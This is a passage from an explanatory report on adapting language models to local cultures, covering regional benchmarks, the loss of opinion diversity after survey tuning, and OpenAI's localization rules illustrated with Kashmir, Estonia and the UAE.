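Preference tuning had raised the charter score by much more, 22.5 points, while general knowledge and mathematics improved too. The judge in that stage rated only helpfulness and never saw the charter, so much of the charter score seems to measure general answer quality.

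The developers faced one trade-off and chose accuracy, keeping the second model to criticise Apertus's answers. When Apertus criticised its own answers, it followed the charter more closely but lost roughly 3% in mathematics.

Such losses can be easy to misinterpret. Charter training at first made the larger model clearly worse at mathematics, so the team released it without that stage. That result alone would have suggested that values training harms reasoning, but the team later traced the damage to mismatched tokenizer settings between two training runs. With the settings corrected, charter alignment rose by 2.4%, coding improved slightly, chat ability fell by 1.2% and most other scores stayed the same.

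### Japan: Swallow and its neighbours

Adapting existing models to Japanese has produced mixed results. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) retested several adapted models on general questions in Japanese and on questions about Japanese culture. On the general questions, a Swallow version of Llama 3.1 8B beat its base model, as did bakeneko, a 32-billion-parameter adaptation of Qwen2.5. Two other 32-billion-parameter adaptations of Qwen, from the companies ABEJA and ELYZA, sometimes did worse than their base models even in Japanese. When the starting models are similar, the result seems to depend on the details of the training.

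*JOR-Bench* (2026) tests models on operations research problems, which are harder and require finding the best way to allocate limited resources. It compares newer Swallow models with the Qwen3 models they are built on. The table shows Swallow's average accuracy minus Qwen3's, in percentage points.

| Size | Problems in English | Problems in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | −18.7 | −23.5 |
| 32B | −13.7 | −7.4 |

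These losses are large, and at 8 billion parameters the Japanese training didn't help even with problems in Japanese. But on one of the five sets of problems, the larger Swallow model beat Qwen3 by 16.1 points in English and 25.6 in Japanese. Results also varied with the software library the models wrote their solutions for. On another set, Swallow beat Qwen3 at both sizes with one library, but only at the larger size with a second. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may therefore be unfamiliarity with a particular programming tool.

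### Which local tests measure values

A higher score on a "local" test can mean that a model writes better Tamil, knows more about Thailand or gives advice that suits a Filipino family. The regional reports use all three kinds of test.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| LINDSEA, part of SEA-HELM | Language: grammar in Southeast Asian languages |
| Global MMLU-Lite and Thai Exam, part of SEA-HELM | General knowledge in local languages |
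| SEA-NLI, part of SEA-HELM | Cultural knowledge: how local things relate to each other |
| KALAHI, part of SEA-HELM | Norms: fitting responses to everyday situations in the Philippines |
| SwitzerlandQA | Knowledge of Switzerland |
| Apertus charter test | Values, but those of a published charter |
| Ratings of Arabic answers | Cultural appropriateness, as judged by GPT-4o |

Of the SEA-HELM tests, KALAHI comes closest to measuring values. Filipinos helped to write it, and the current version asks the model to write a response rather than choose one. However, it covers only Filipino, one of the seven languages, and SEA-HELM combines it with SEA-NLI into a single culture score. The larger SEA-LION model's culture score in Filipino rose from 53.1 to 71.7, which could reflect better knowledge, more socially appropriate responses or both.

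None of these tests compares a model's answers with survey responses from people in the region. A model could improve on them and still have the gap that the Indian model Sarvam-M showed between knowing local customs and matching local opinion. A developer who wants to claim cultural alignment would also need to test the model against survey data.

### The culture funnel

Regional knowledge may not carry over into behaviour partly because culture makes up a smaller share of later training data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million texts and prompts from ten datasets. The tags recorded whether a text involved culture, its subject, the place it concerned and, for post-training data, the kind of task.

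| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Cultural content in the training data drops mainly between pretraining and post-training. In Sahu and colleagues' figures, the preference data has more cultural content than the fine-tuning data, although the paper describes a steady decline through the stages.

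Much of the drop is due to subject matter, since mathematics makes up 42% of the fine-tuning prompts and hardly any of the pretraining sample. If each subject had kept its pretraining share of cultural content, the change in subjects would still have lowered the total from 65% to about 35%. The rest of the drop, from about 35% to 12%, happened within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share fell from 88% to 49%.

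The comparison probably exaggerates the decline in cultural content from pretraining to post-training. The researchers tagged whole web documents from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival or a town. They also sampled the web text to give each language other than English equal weight. The tags are uncertain too, because human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Still, a fall from 65% to 12% is too large for these problems to explain easily. The fall isn't inevitable, since the Aya Dataset, which volunteers in many countries wrote for instruction tuning, has 68% cultural content.

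### What tagging did for cultural benchmarks

The researchers tried two ways of using the tags. Both involved Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and a version of Dolci with prompts translated into 66 languages.

The first method fine-tuned the finished model further on the 15% of examples with cultural content. The second started from the base model and used all the examples, with the tags written out as text. The researchers added the tags to the end of each prompt and the beginning of each answer, then deleted many of them at random, including all the prompt tags in half of the examples, so the model had to learn to work out the tags itself. The table shows how each method changed accuracy, in percentage points. The baseline for the second method is the same base model trained on the same examples without tags.

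| Test | Cultural examples only | All examples, with tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (school maths) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global-MMLU | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Training on cultural examples alone barely improved the model's cultural performance and made it worse at mathematics. Tagging improved two of the three cultural tests without reducing accuracy on either general test. It makes sense that the third, BLEnD, did not improve, because the tags add no facts about any culture. They may help the model identify a question as being about, for example, manners in Egypt before it starts to answer.

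Two details weaken the case that the *cultural* tags caused the improvement. The model also received tags for subject, task, place and language, and the experiment has no version that leaves out only the cultural ones. The instructions for the tagging model also illustrated its categories with examples from NormAd and BBQ, the two cultural tests that improved, so the tags may suit those tests unusually well.

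### Evidence against a necessary trade-off

Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, test fairly directly whether cultural adaptation always reduces accuracy. If it does, a model trained on culturally adapted material should do worse even on questions unrelated to culture. They started from English prompts by real users and translated 10,000 into each of 12 European languages. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote the translations in different ways and answered them. The cultural version replaced references that would seem out of place, so a question about Thanksgiving dishes might become one about Christmas in Germany. It left technical instructions and other neutral material unchanged.

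The researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model on each version, together with the same kinds of general data. The table gives accuracy on 200 culturally agnostic and 200 culturally sensitive Global-MMLU questions, in English, German and Spanish.

| Prompts in training | Agnostic | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 0.677 | 0.605 |
| Translated, then made more natural | 0.676 | 0.635 |
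| Made natural and culturally adapted | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Made natural and more difficult | 0.708 | 0.666 |
| Half adapted, half more difficult | 0.683 | 0.642 |

Cultural adaptation raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the agnostic questions and 6.5 points on the sensitive ones, compared with plain translation. The smaller gain is about five questions in 200 and could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss. Accuracy also rose on other tests. On school maths it went from 56.2% to 66.0%, although the scores suggest that the researchers used 200 questions for the translated version and 250 for the adapted one.

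It is less clear that cultural adaptation caused the gains. Making the prompts harder without adapting them helped almost exactly as much on the culturally sensitive questions. Most of those questions concern the United States, so changes such as replacing Thanksgiving with Christmas are unlikely to help a model answer them. Accuracy on Global-MMLU in English also rose by six points, although the researchers had rewritten only the prompts in other languages. The rewriting probably improved the training data in some more general way.

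The study therefore shows that cultural adaptation and accuracy can improve together, at least for knowledge in European languages. It does not test whether this holds when a developer changes a model's values. Sahu and colleagues' first method trained on cultural examples alone and hurt performance in maths, whereas Mora and colleagues changed the cultural references but kept maths, code and reasoning data in the mix, and found no loss.

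## How tuning to a culture can erase variation within it

Suppose 60% of a country's adults think children should learn obedience at home, and the other 40% think children should learn independence. A model that always answers "obedience" agrees with a randomly chosen adult 60% of the time. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Scoring models by how often they match individual people therefore rewards a model that repeats a stereotype over one that accurately represents the country's range of views.

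Researchers call this loss of variation "flattening". A flattened model may give the same answer for every Egyptian, or the same answer for Egyptians and Danes. Its alignment score can rise while this happens, and a test such as MMLU would not detect it.

### Higher alignment, fewer different answers

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues tuned six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Jordan and Uruguay. Each model then answered 31 questions as 80 other people from each country.

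The alignment score is the average soft accuracy between the model's answers and those people's real answers. To measure diversity, the researchers paired people from different countries, calculated the soft accuracy between the model's answers for the two, and subtracted it from 100. A model that gives everyone the same answers scores 0 for diversity.

Tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points in all six models, and diversity fell below 11 in every tuned version. The table also shows how often each model chose the most common human answer and how many different options it used per question.

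| Model | Diversity, before → after | Most common answer, before → after | Options used, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
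| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| People | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned models anchor on the majority. Their figures support the claim that the models collapse onto one answer better than the claim that this answer is the majority's. After tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave almost everyone the same answer to a given question, but that answer was the most common human one only 55.6% of the time. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models said "not very much" every time. The researchers suggest that this answer is a safe choice because it lies close to most people's. However, always answering "somewhat" would have been safer, with a soft accuracy of about 79, compared with 74 for "not very much".

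The collapse doesn't seem to come from American or Australian data. Diversity was just as low in versions trained without those two countries, and Gemma's fell to 0.5. Leaving them out also worsened the fit for one poorly served group of Nigerians in all six models, while training on all 14 countries worsened it in three and improved it in the other three.

The researchers used greedy decoding, which makes the results look more extreme. Even a model that had learned the 60/40 split perfectly would output "obedience" every time, unless something in the description of the person made the other answer more likely. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that has lost the minority view from one that still gives it a 40% probability.

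Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the flattening occurs because tuning compresses many cultures into a small part of the model's internal representation. Neural networks tend to settle on simple (low-rank) solutions, which vary in few independent ways. To test the hypothesis, they listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, before and after tuning. In most cases, less than 10% of the neurons on the untuned model's list were also on the tuned model's list. The researchers present their explanation as an interpretation, not as proof of a cause. The flattening could equally have caused the narrowing, since a model that gives everyone the same answer may need fewer neurons.

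### Half the human spread

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured variation within countries directly. The test data were 10,000 answers from people in 12 countries to six World Values Survey questions that the tuned models had not trained on. Each model read a description of a respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, religion, trust in others and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. It then predicted that person's answer. The measure of variation is

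dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei calculated this for each question in each country and averaged the results. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means the model gives everyone the same answer.

The most accurate of the 16 models and tuned versions was a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which AI2 built from Llama 3.1 and Ziaei tuned further on survey answers with DPO. Ziaei's tuning raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but lowered its dispersion retention from 0.64 to 0.50. The tuned model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in the five Western countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. Accuracy alone would not have shown the low spread in Nigeria, because the model was right more often about Nigerians (60.9%) than about Britons (53.5%).

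Two simple baselines help interpret the 57.9%. Giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of country, is right 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Giving each country's most common answer is right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model, even though it ignores everything about the person except nationality. This second baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes the most common answers from the test data itself.

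One of the six questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The tuned Tülu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. Kenyans' average answer was 3.44, so the model was wrong as a predictor of what they told the survey, although most people would want an assistant to answer 1 when asked for its own view. GPT-4o also gave a single answer for all respondents, so survey tuning isn't the only possible cause.

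### Where the spread went

AI2 publishes a checkpoint from each stage of Tülu 3's post-training, so Ziaei could trace the loss from the original Llama model onwards.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread kept, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
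| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Survey tuning of the preference-tuned model | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

About half the spread disappeared during general supervised fine-tuning, before any survey training, and accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. The gap between Western and other countries opened at the same stage. Some of the lost spread was noise, because the pretrained model's answers were more spread out than people's. But the later stages didn't correct the imbalance, and survey tuning made it worse.

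Ziaei then tested whether the variation was still present in the model's probabilities and merely hidden by greedy decoding. With sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a model that had learned a 60/40 split would show it. Only 3.7% of the tuned Tülu model's answers changed, and its dispersion retention went from 0.50 to 0.51. The model was putting nearly all its probability on one answer. (Ziaei didn't try temperatures above 1.)

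The DPO formula helps to explain why. In each training pair, the chosen answer was the respondent's own and the rejected one was a different answer from somebody else. On the 60/40 question, "obedience" would win 60% of such pairs. If the descriptions don't reveal who holds which view, the formula is satisfied when

β × log(factor by which the odds of "obedience" grow) = log(0.6 / 0.4)

Ziaei set β to 0.05, so the odds would grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. An initially undecided model would end up answering "obedience" 99.97% of the time. Real training stops well short of this point but moves the model in the same direction, because DPO trains it to satisfy the preference of even a modest majority rather than to reproduce the proportion of people who hold that preference.

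Reinforcement learning can have the same flaw even when the reward comes from the real distribution. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward proportional to each answer's popularity in the country. In the example, "obedience" would receive a reward of 1 and "independence" 0.67, so the model would maximize its reward by never saying "independence". The model's dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on survey answers lowered dispersion retention only to 0.68 and raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9%.

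### Accuracy at predicting people

Ziaei describes these results as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, where accuracy means predicting what a particular person told a survey. Tuning could narrow a model's range of answers without making it worse at solving problems or recalling facts, but neither Ziaei nor Zhang and colleagues tested their tuned models on anything like MMLU. Their results cover only the typical answer and the range of answers, which are two parts of cultural fit.

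The two kinds of accuracy also have different upper limits. A perfect score on a maths test is possible, but people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) cites an experiment with a long-running American survey in which people's repeated answers matched 79.5% of the time. In that experiment, models' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 72.8% when the models had survey and interview material about each person. Models can therefore become more accurate by using better information about individuals, without relying on the majority answer.

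### How much variation a prediction can keep

Some loss of spread comes with the task. Statisticians divide the variance of people's answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between descriptions + average variance within descriptions

People with different descriptions differ on average, as a devout 60-year-old might from a secular student, but people who share a description also disagree with each other. A method that makes one best guess per description can reproduce only the differences between descriptions. If descriptions account for 10% of the variance, the guesses will have about 32% of the human standard deviation, because standard deviation is the square root of variance.

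Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor of this kind would have an average dispersion retention of 0.31. In each Western country, the tuned Tülu model kept at least 1.7 times as much spread as that predictor would. In Nigeria it kept 0.11, where the predictor would keep 0.31, and in Ethiopia it kept 0.16, where the predictor would keep 0.38. So in those two countries the model lost even differences that the descriptions gave it enough information to predict.

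Conventional statistical methods also predict answers that vary less than people's real ones. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) used four such methods to predict Europeans' attitudes to AI, and the predictions kept 45% to 55% of the real spread. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) kept 72% of the spread in a Taiwanese election survey, while three language models kept 67% to 85%. A low figure for a culturally tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the tuning did harm. Stronger evidence would come from comparing it with the same model's figure before tuning.

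### Closer to the population with less variation

A model's answers can flatten even as their overall fit to a country improves. Survey tuning reduced the Tülu model's Wasserstein distance to the human answers from 0.69 to 0.55. The distance depends on where the answers are centred as well as how widely they spread. Suppose half a population answers 2 on a ten-point scale and half answers 4. A model that always answers 3 has no spread but is only 1 point away, while one that answers 6 and 8 equally often has the right spread but is 4 points away. Ziaei therefore describes the problem as a loss of spread rather than a general loss of fit. But the pretrained Llama model had a distance of 0.52, so all the later training brought the model no closer to the population.

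Ziaei also tested a simple fix called prior mixing. For each simulated person, the software uses the tuned Tülu model with 95% probability and an untuned Qwen 3.5 9B otherwise. On 8,005 held-out answers, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's dispersion retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36, which is still low.

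Some of the recovered spread may be error, since the Qwen model alone was right only 39% of the time. A few extreme answers can also greatly raise a standard deviation. On the question about wife-beating, a model that answered 1 for 95% of Nigerians and 10 for the rest would have a standard deviation of 1.96, close to the real 1.99, but an average of 1.45 instead of the real 2.23. The small fall in distance suggests that mixing made the answers slightly more realistic overall, but dispersion retention alone couldn't have shown that.

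Asking a model directly for the distribution of answers produces too much variation instead of too little. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state the probability of each answer and then sampled from those probabilities, its dispersion retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34, well above the human level, and its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%.

### When fine-tuning restores variation

The strongest evidence against the idea that tuning must flatten a model comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They trained LoRA adapters for four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on the World Values Survey and two American surveys. For each question and demographic group, they calculated the probability that two independent answers would be the same:

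C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Here p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the n options. C is 0.52 for the 60/40 population and 1 for a model that always says "obedience". Dividing the model's C by the population's gives 1.92. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers vary as much as the population's.

Before tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Tuning on smaller datasets could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one American survey started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 before it recovered. The models' answer shares also moved much closer to the human ones, which matching the human level of variation doesn't guarantee, since a 40/60 split has the same C as a 60/40 one.

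Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can do this because it penalises the model by −log of the probability it gave to each person's answer, rather than counting matches. On the 60/40 question, a model that gives "obedience" a probability of 60% has an average penalty of 0.67, the lowest possible. At 95%, the average penalty rises to 1.23 because the model gives the minority's answer a probability of only 5%.

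Greedy decoding therefore probably explains much of the conflict with Zhang and colleagues. They had 24,324 training examples, far more than 3,000, but they looked only at each model's top answer, whereas Skobelev and colleagues read the full probabilities. In Ziaei's tuned Tülu model, by contrast, the probabilities themselves had collapsed. That model was trained with DPO. Ziaei also tested on new questions, while Skobelev and colleagues tested on new respondents.

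In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models to reproduce each country's whole distribution of answers. All seven did worse on new questions than on new countries. Even so, training raised the average similarity between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers and the real distributions from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. On a separate survey, the tuned model also picked the majority answer more often (56% of the time, compared with 47%, for one set of countries), so training on the minority's answers didn't make it worse at identifying the majority's.

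But most of that improvement was not specific to any country. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country's name with a random one, the tuned model still scored 0.786, keeping about four-fifths of the gain. Its answers also varied less between countries than people's do. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) addresses this by also training the model on how answers differ between groups. In tests on five surveys, this method reduced the real data needed by up to 69%.

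### Which uses need the full range

How much the lost variation matters depends on what the model is for. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that researchers should judge simulated respondents by the properties their use requires. Of the four language models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors about individuals but kept only 38% to 54% of the spread. GPT-4.1 mini made larger errors about individuals but kept 79% to 85% of the spread and came closer to the overall distribution on all three topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would therefore be the better choice for filling in one person's missing answer, and GPT-4.1 mini for estimating how divided Europeans are.

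A customer-service assistant usually needs neither, because it has to suit one customer at a time. If it voiced the minority's opinions in a random 40% of its conversations, it would mismatch customers 48% of the time, compared with 40% if it always followed the majority. But always following the majority means that the mismatches fall on the same people every time. A model that still represents both views can ask which one applies, or mention both.

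Someone who tests a policy or a questionnaire on simulated people wants to see how their answers vary. A researcher who used the tuned Tülu model to explore opinion in Nigeria would find a near-consensus that doesn't exist.

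## When local values meet facts: what developers allow to change

A government that orders a local version of an assistant usually wants several changes, which may include the right dialect, better manners, respect for local opinion, compliance with local law, and sometimes a particular account of events. Only some of these changes affect accuracy, so developers need rules about which parts of an answer may vary from country to country.

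### One question, five kinds of change

Suppose a user asks who Kashmir belongs to. India, Pakistan and China each control part of the former princely state, and India and Pakistan have fought wars over it. The table lists five ways a local version could change the answer, and how OpenAI's published rules for its consumer products apply to each.

| Kind of change | Example | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
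| Tone and language | Answering in Hindi, Urdu or Kashmiri | Allowed |
| Etiquette | Taking care with a user who may have lost relatives in the conflict | Allowed |
| Contested moral judgement | Saying whether Kashmiris should vote on their future | No stance by default |
| Legally restricted content | Leaving out a map that breaks Indian law | Allowed if the law requires it and the answer discloses it |
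| Factual claim | Saying which country governs Srinagar | Not allowed |

Some changes are harder to classify than the table suggests. Indian officials call the area under Pakistani control "Pakistan-occupied Kashmir", and Pakistanis call one part of it "Azad", or free, Kashmir. Each name implies a view about who ought to govern, even though the choice looks like a matter of language. A developer who let local versions use either name would be letting in a political judgement. The name "Pakistan-administered Kashmir" describes only who is in charge.

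Legal restrictions are easier to separate from the facts. Indian law makes it an offence to publish a map of India that differs from the official survey, which shows all of Kashmir as Indian. A model could leave out the map, explain why, and still describe in words who controls each part of Kashmir.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's main statement on localization is *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a post from February 6, 2026. Its basic rule is that a local version may affect language or tone but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to omit something, the model has to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify any information added. For example, if a law required every answer about Kashmir to call the whole territory Indian,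 the model would have to label that statement as an addition.

Disclosure is much better than silent removal, because the user at least knows to look elsewhere. But it only works if the government allows it, and OpenAI does not say in the post what it would do if a law also banned the notice.

The policy rests on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Explicit instructions from a user or developer override user-level defaults, and hints in the context can override guidelines. In consumer products, localization may override only guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

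Honesty and objectivity are user-level defaults, so localization alone can't override them. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the most scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, whatever the local opinion. One example in the Spec concerns the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some of their rulings conflict with human rights standards. Calling jirgas outdated would be disrespectful, and leaving out the criticism would change the balance of facts.

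The rule that no topic is off limits has less protection, because it is only a guideline. The Spec illustrates it with a question about Tiananmen Square. One bad answer refuses to discuss it, and another describes the square as a historic site and leaves out the 1989 massacre. The second answer also breaks the rule against withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An open refusal is easier to reconcile with the rest of the Spec, so a local version that declined to discuss certain subjects might break only a guideline, which localization is allowed to override. (The February post would still require a notice if the refusal was due to a law.)

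OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a structure built around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. A user who mentions living in Lahore should therefore get the same facts about Kashmir as one in Delhi. Under the new version, models should also follow relevant social norms by default, which gives them a clearer basis for adapting etiquette.

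Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new and old versions of the spec and found that the red-line principles, which contain the rule on localization, had not changed. The description of root rules now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws", though the older version also mentioned laws. This could cause difficulties in countries that restrict political speech, because a model has to determine whether a true answer is itself a violation.

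### Where the promises stop

The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it. In the October 2025 text, the commitments on localization and transparency apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers who build on its models and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. A ministry or a school system could be either a developer or an administrator.

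OpenAI's justification is that anyone can still use the ordinary ChatGPT. That is reasonable where the ordinary version is available and people know how it differs from the local one. The justification is weaker if a government office or classroom offers only the local version.

The Spec also allows outside developers to choose a viewpoint for the model. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks its opinion. The user may not know about the instruction. By the same rule, a developer could build an assistant that always argues for India's claim to Kashmir, or for Pakistan's. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception, but an openly partisan assistant wouldn't necessarily break them.

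OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that in products such as ChatGPT it will never use system messages, which are instructions it adds to a conversation itself, to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also explains that truthfulness and objectivity are harder to override than style so that a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it explicitly, which keeps the change visible. This reasoning holds for users who give the instruction themselves, but it does not protect users whose government or employer has given it for them.

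### Estonia's student version

The localized version that OpenAI named in its February post is for students in Estonia and incorporates the national curriculum and local approaches to teaching. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia per integrar la IA* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes the tool, which upper secondary schools have piloted, as a ChatGPT that asks questions. Making pupils work towards an answer reflects a value about teaching and doesn't require any fact to change.

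The deployment is large for a small country. Estonia gave nearly 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades free access to ChatGPT, as PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország* reported in June 2026. OpenAI counts more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in the first year, including those at universities. By September, AI Leap, the national programme behind the school project, was preparing to expand to vocational schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

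Early reactions from students were poor. In *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report on education, 182 respondents rated the programme's student app, ITI, 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning that critics outnumbered enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points. It is unclear whether ITI is the localized ChatGPT or a separate product. OpenAI notes in the report that usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. Results on learning were still pending from a study of 20,000 students with the University of Tartu and Stanford.

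The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has also assessed the programme's risks. AI Leap says this work is meant to help AI support learning, teaching and "the values of Estonian education". The outside assessment is a useful precedent because neither the supplier nor the ministry is judging its own product.

Even a curriculum can raise questions of fact. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while official Russian accounts have described a lawful accession, and some Estonian pupils grow up in Russian-speaking homes. The historical evidence supports the Estonian account, so the curriculum is accurate on this point. But any national curriculum gives some events more space than others, and a model that copied its emphasis in every answer could give an unbalanced account without stating anything false.

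### The version for the United Arab Emirates

The request from the UAE was harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor on the same day as OpenAI's post, reported that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, an AI group whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

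That hope came from a single unnamed source, and details were still under discussion, so the report doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it. The request mixes at least three kinds of change. The dialect concerns language, the content restrictions concern law, and a political line mostly concerns contested judgement, though it becomes a factual matter if it affects how the model describes an arrest or a war.

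The risk that a model misleads people depends partly on who uses it. Civil servants already write letters and speeches that present the government's position, and a model that helps them do this need not mislead anyone. But if the government put the same model on a public website as a general source of information, citizens could mistake the official line for a neutral account. OpenAI's promise of objectivity in its consumer products would not necessarily cover either use. Its ban on using its models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes applies to all deployments, including those for governments, but sets a much lower standard than balance.

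OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adapted only where Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might be told that the request violates local law. Such a message openly discloses the restriction, but it could also frighten people into not asking, a harm that counting disclosed omissions would not measure.

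Enforcing such restrictions is difficult. A language model can give different answers to the same question, users can sometimes trick it into ignoring its limits, and people can run open models on their own devices. OpenAI adjusts a model for a local version through post-training rather than retraining the whole model, so knowledge from pretraining could still appear in its answers.

The relationship has since grown. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, after its crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* says the agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education. It also describes a separate pilot in which AI helps check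 applications to import food and officials make the final decisions. In Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), a senior official says the partnership began early in the year. It remains unclear whether OpenAI has delivered the version that Semafor described, or what political instructions it contains.

The UAE also has its own Arabic model, Jais 3, from an Abu Dhabi university and the company Inception42, as Arafa (2026) reported in October in *Talking your language*. A government with a domestic model can set the model's political line without asking a foreign supplier. That weakens OpenAI's bargaining position, though OpenAI's most capable models remain hard to replace.

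### Other rules: Anthropic and China

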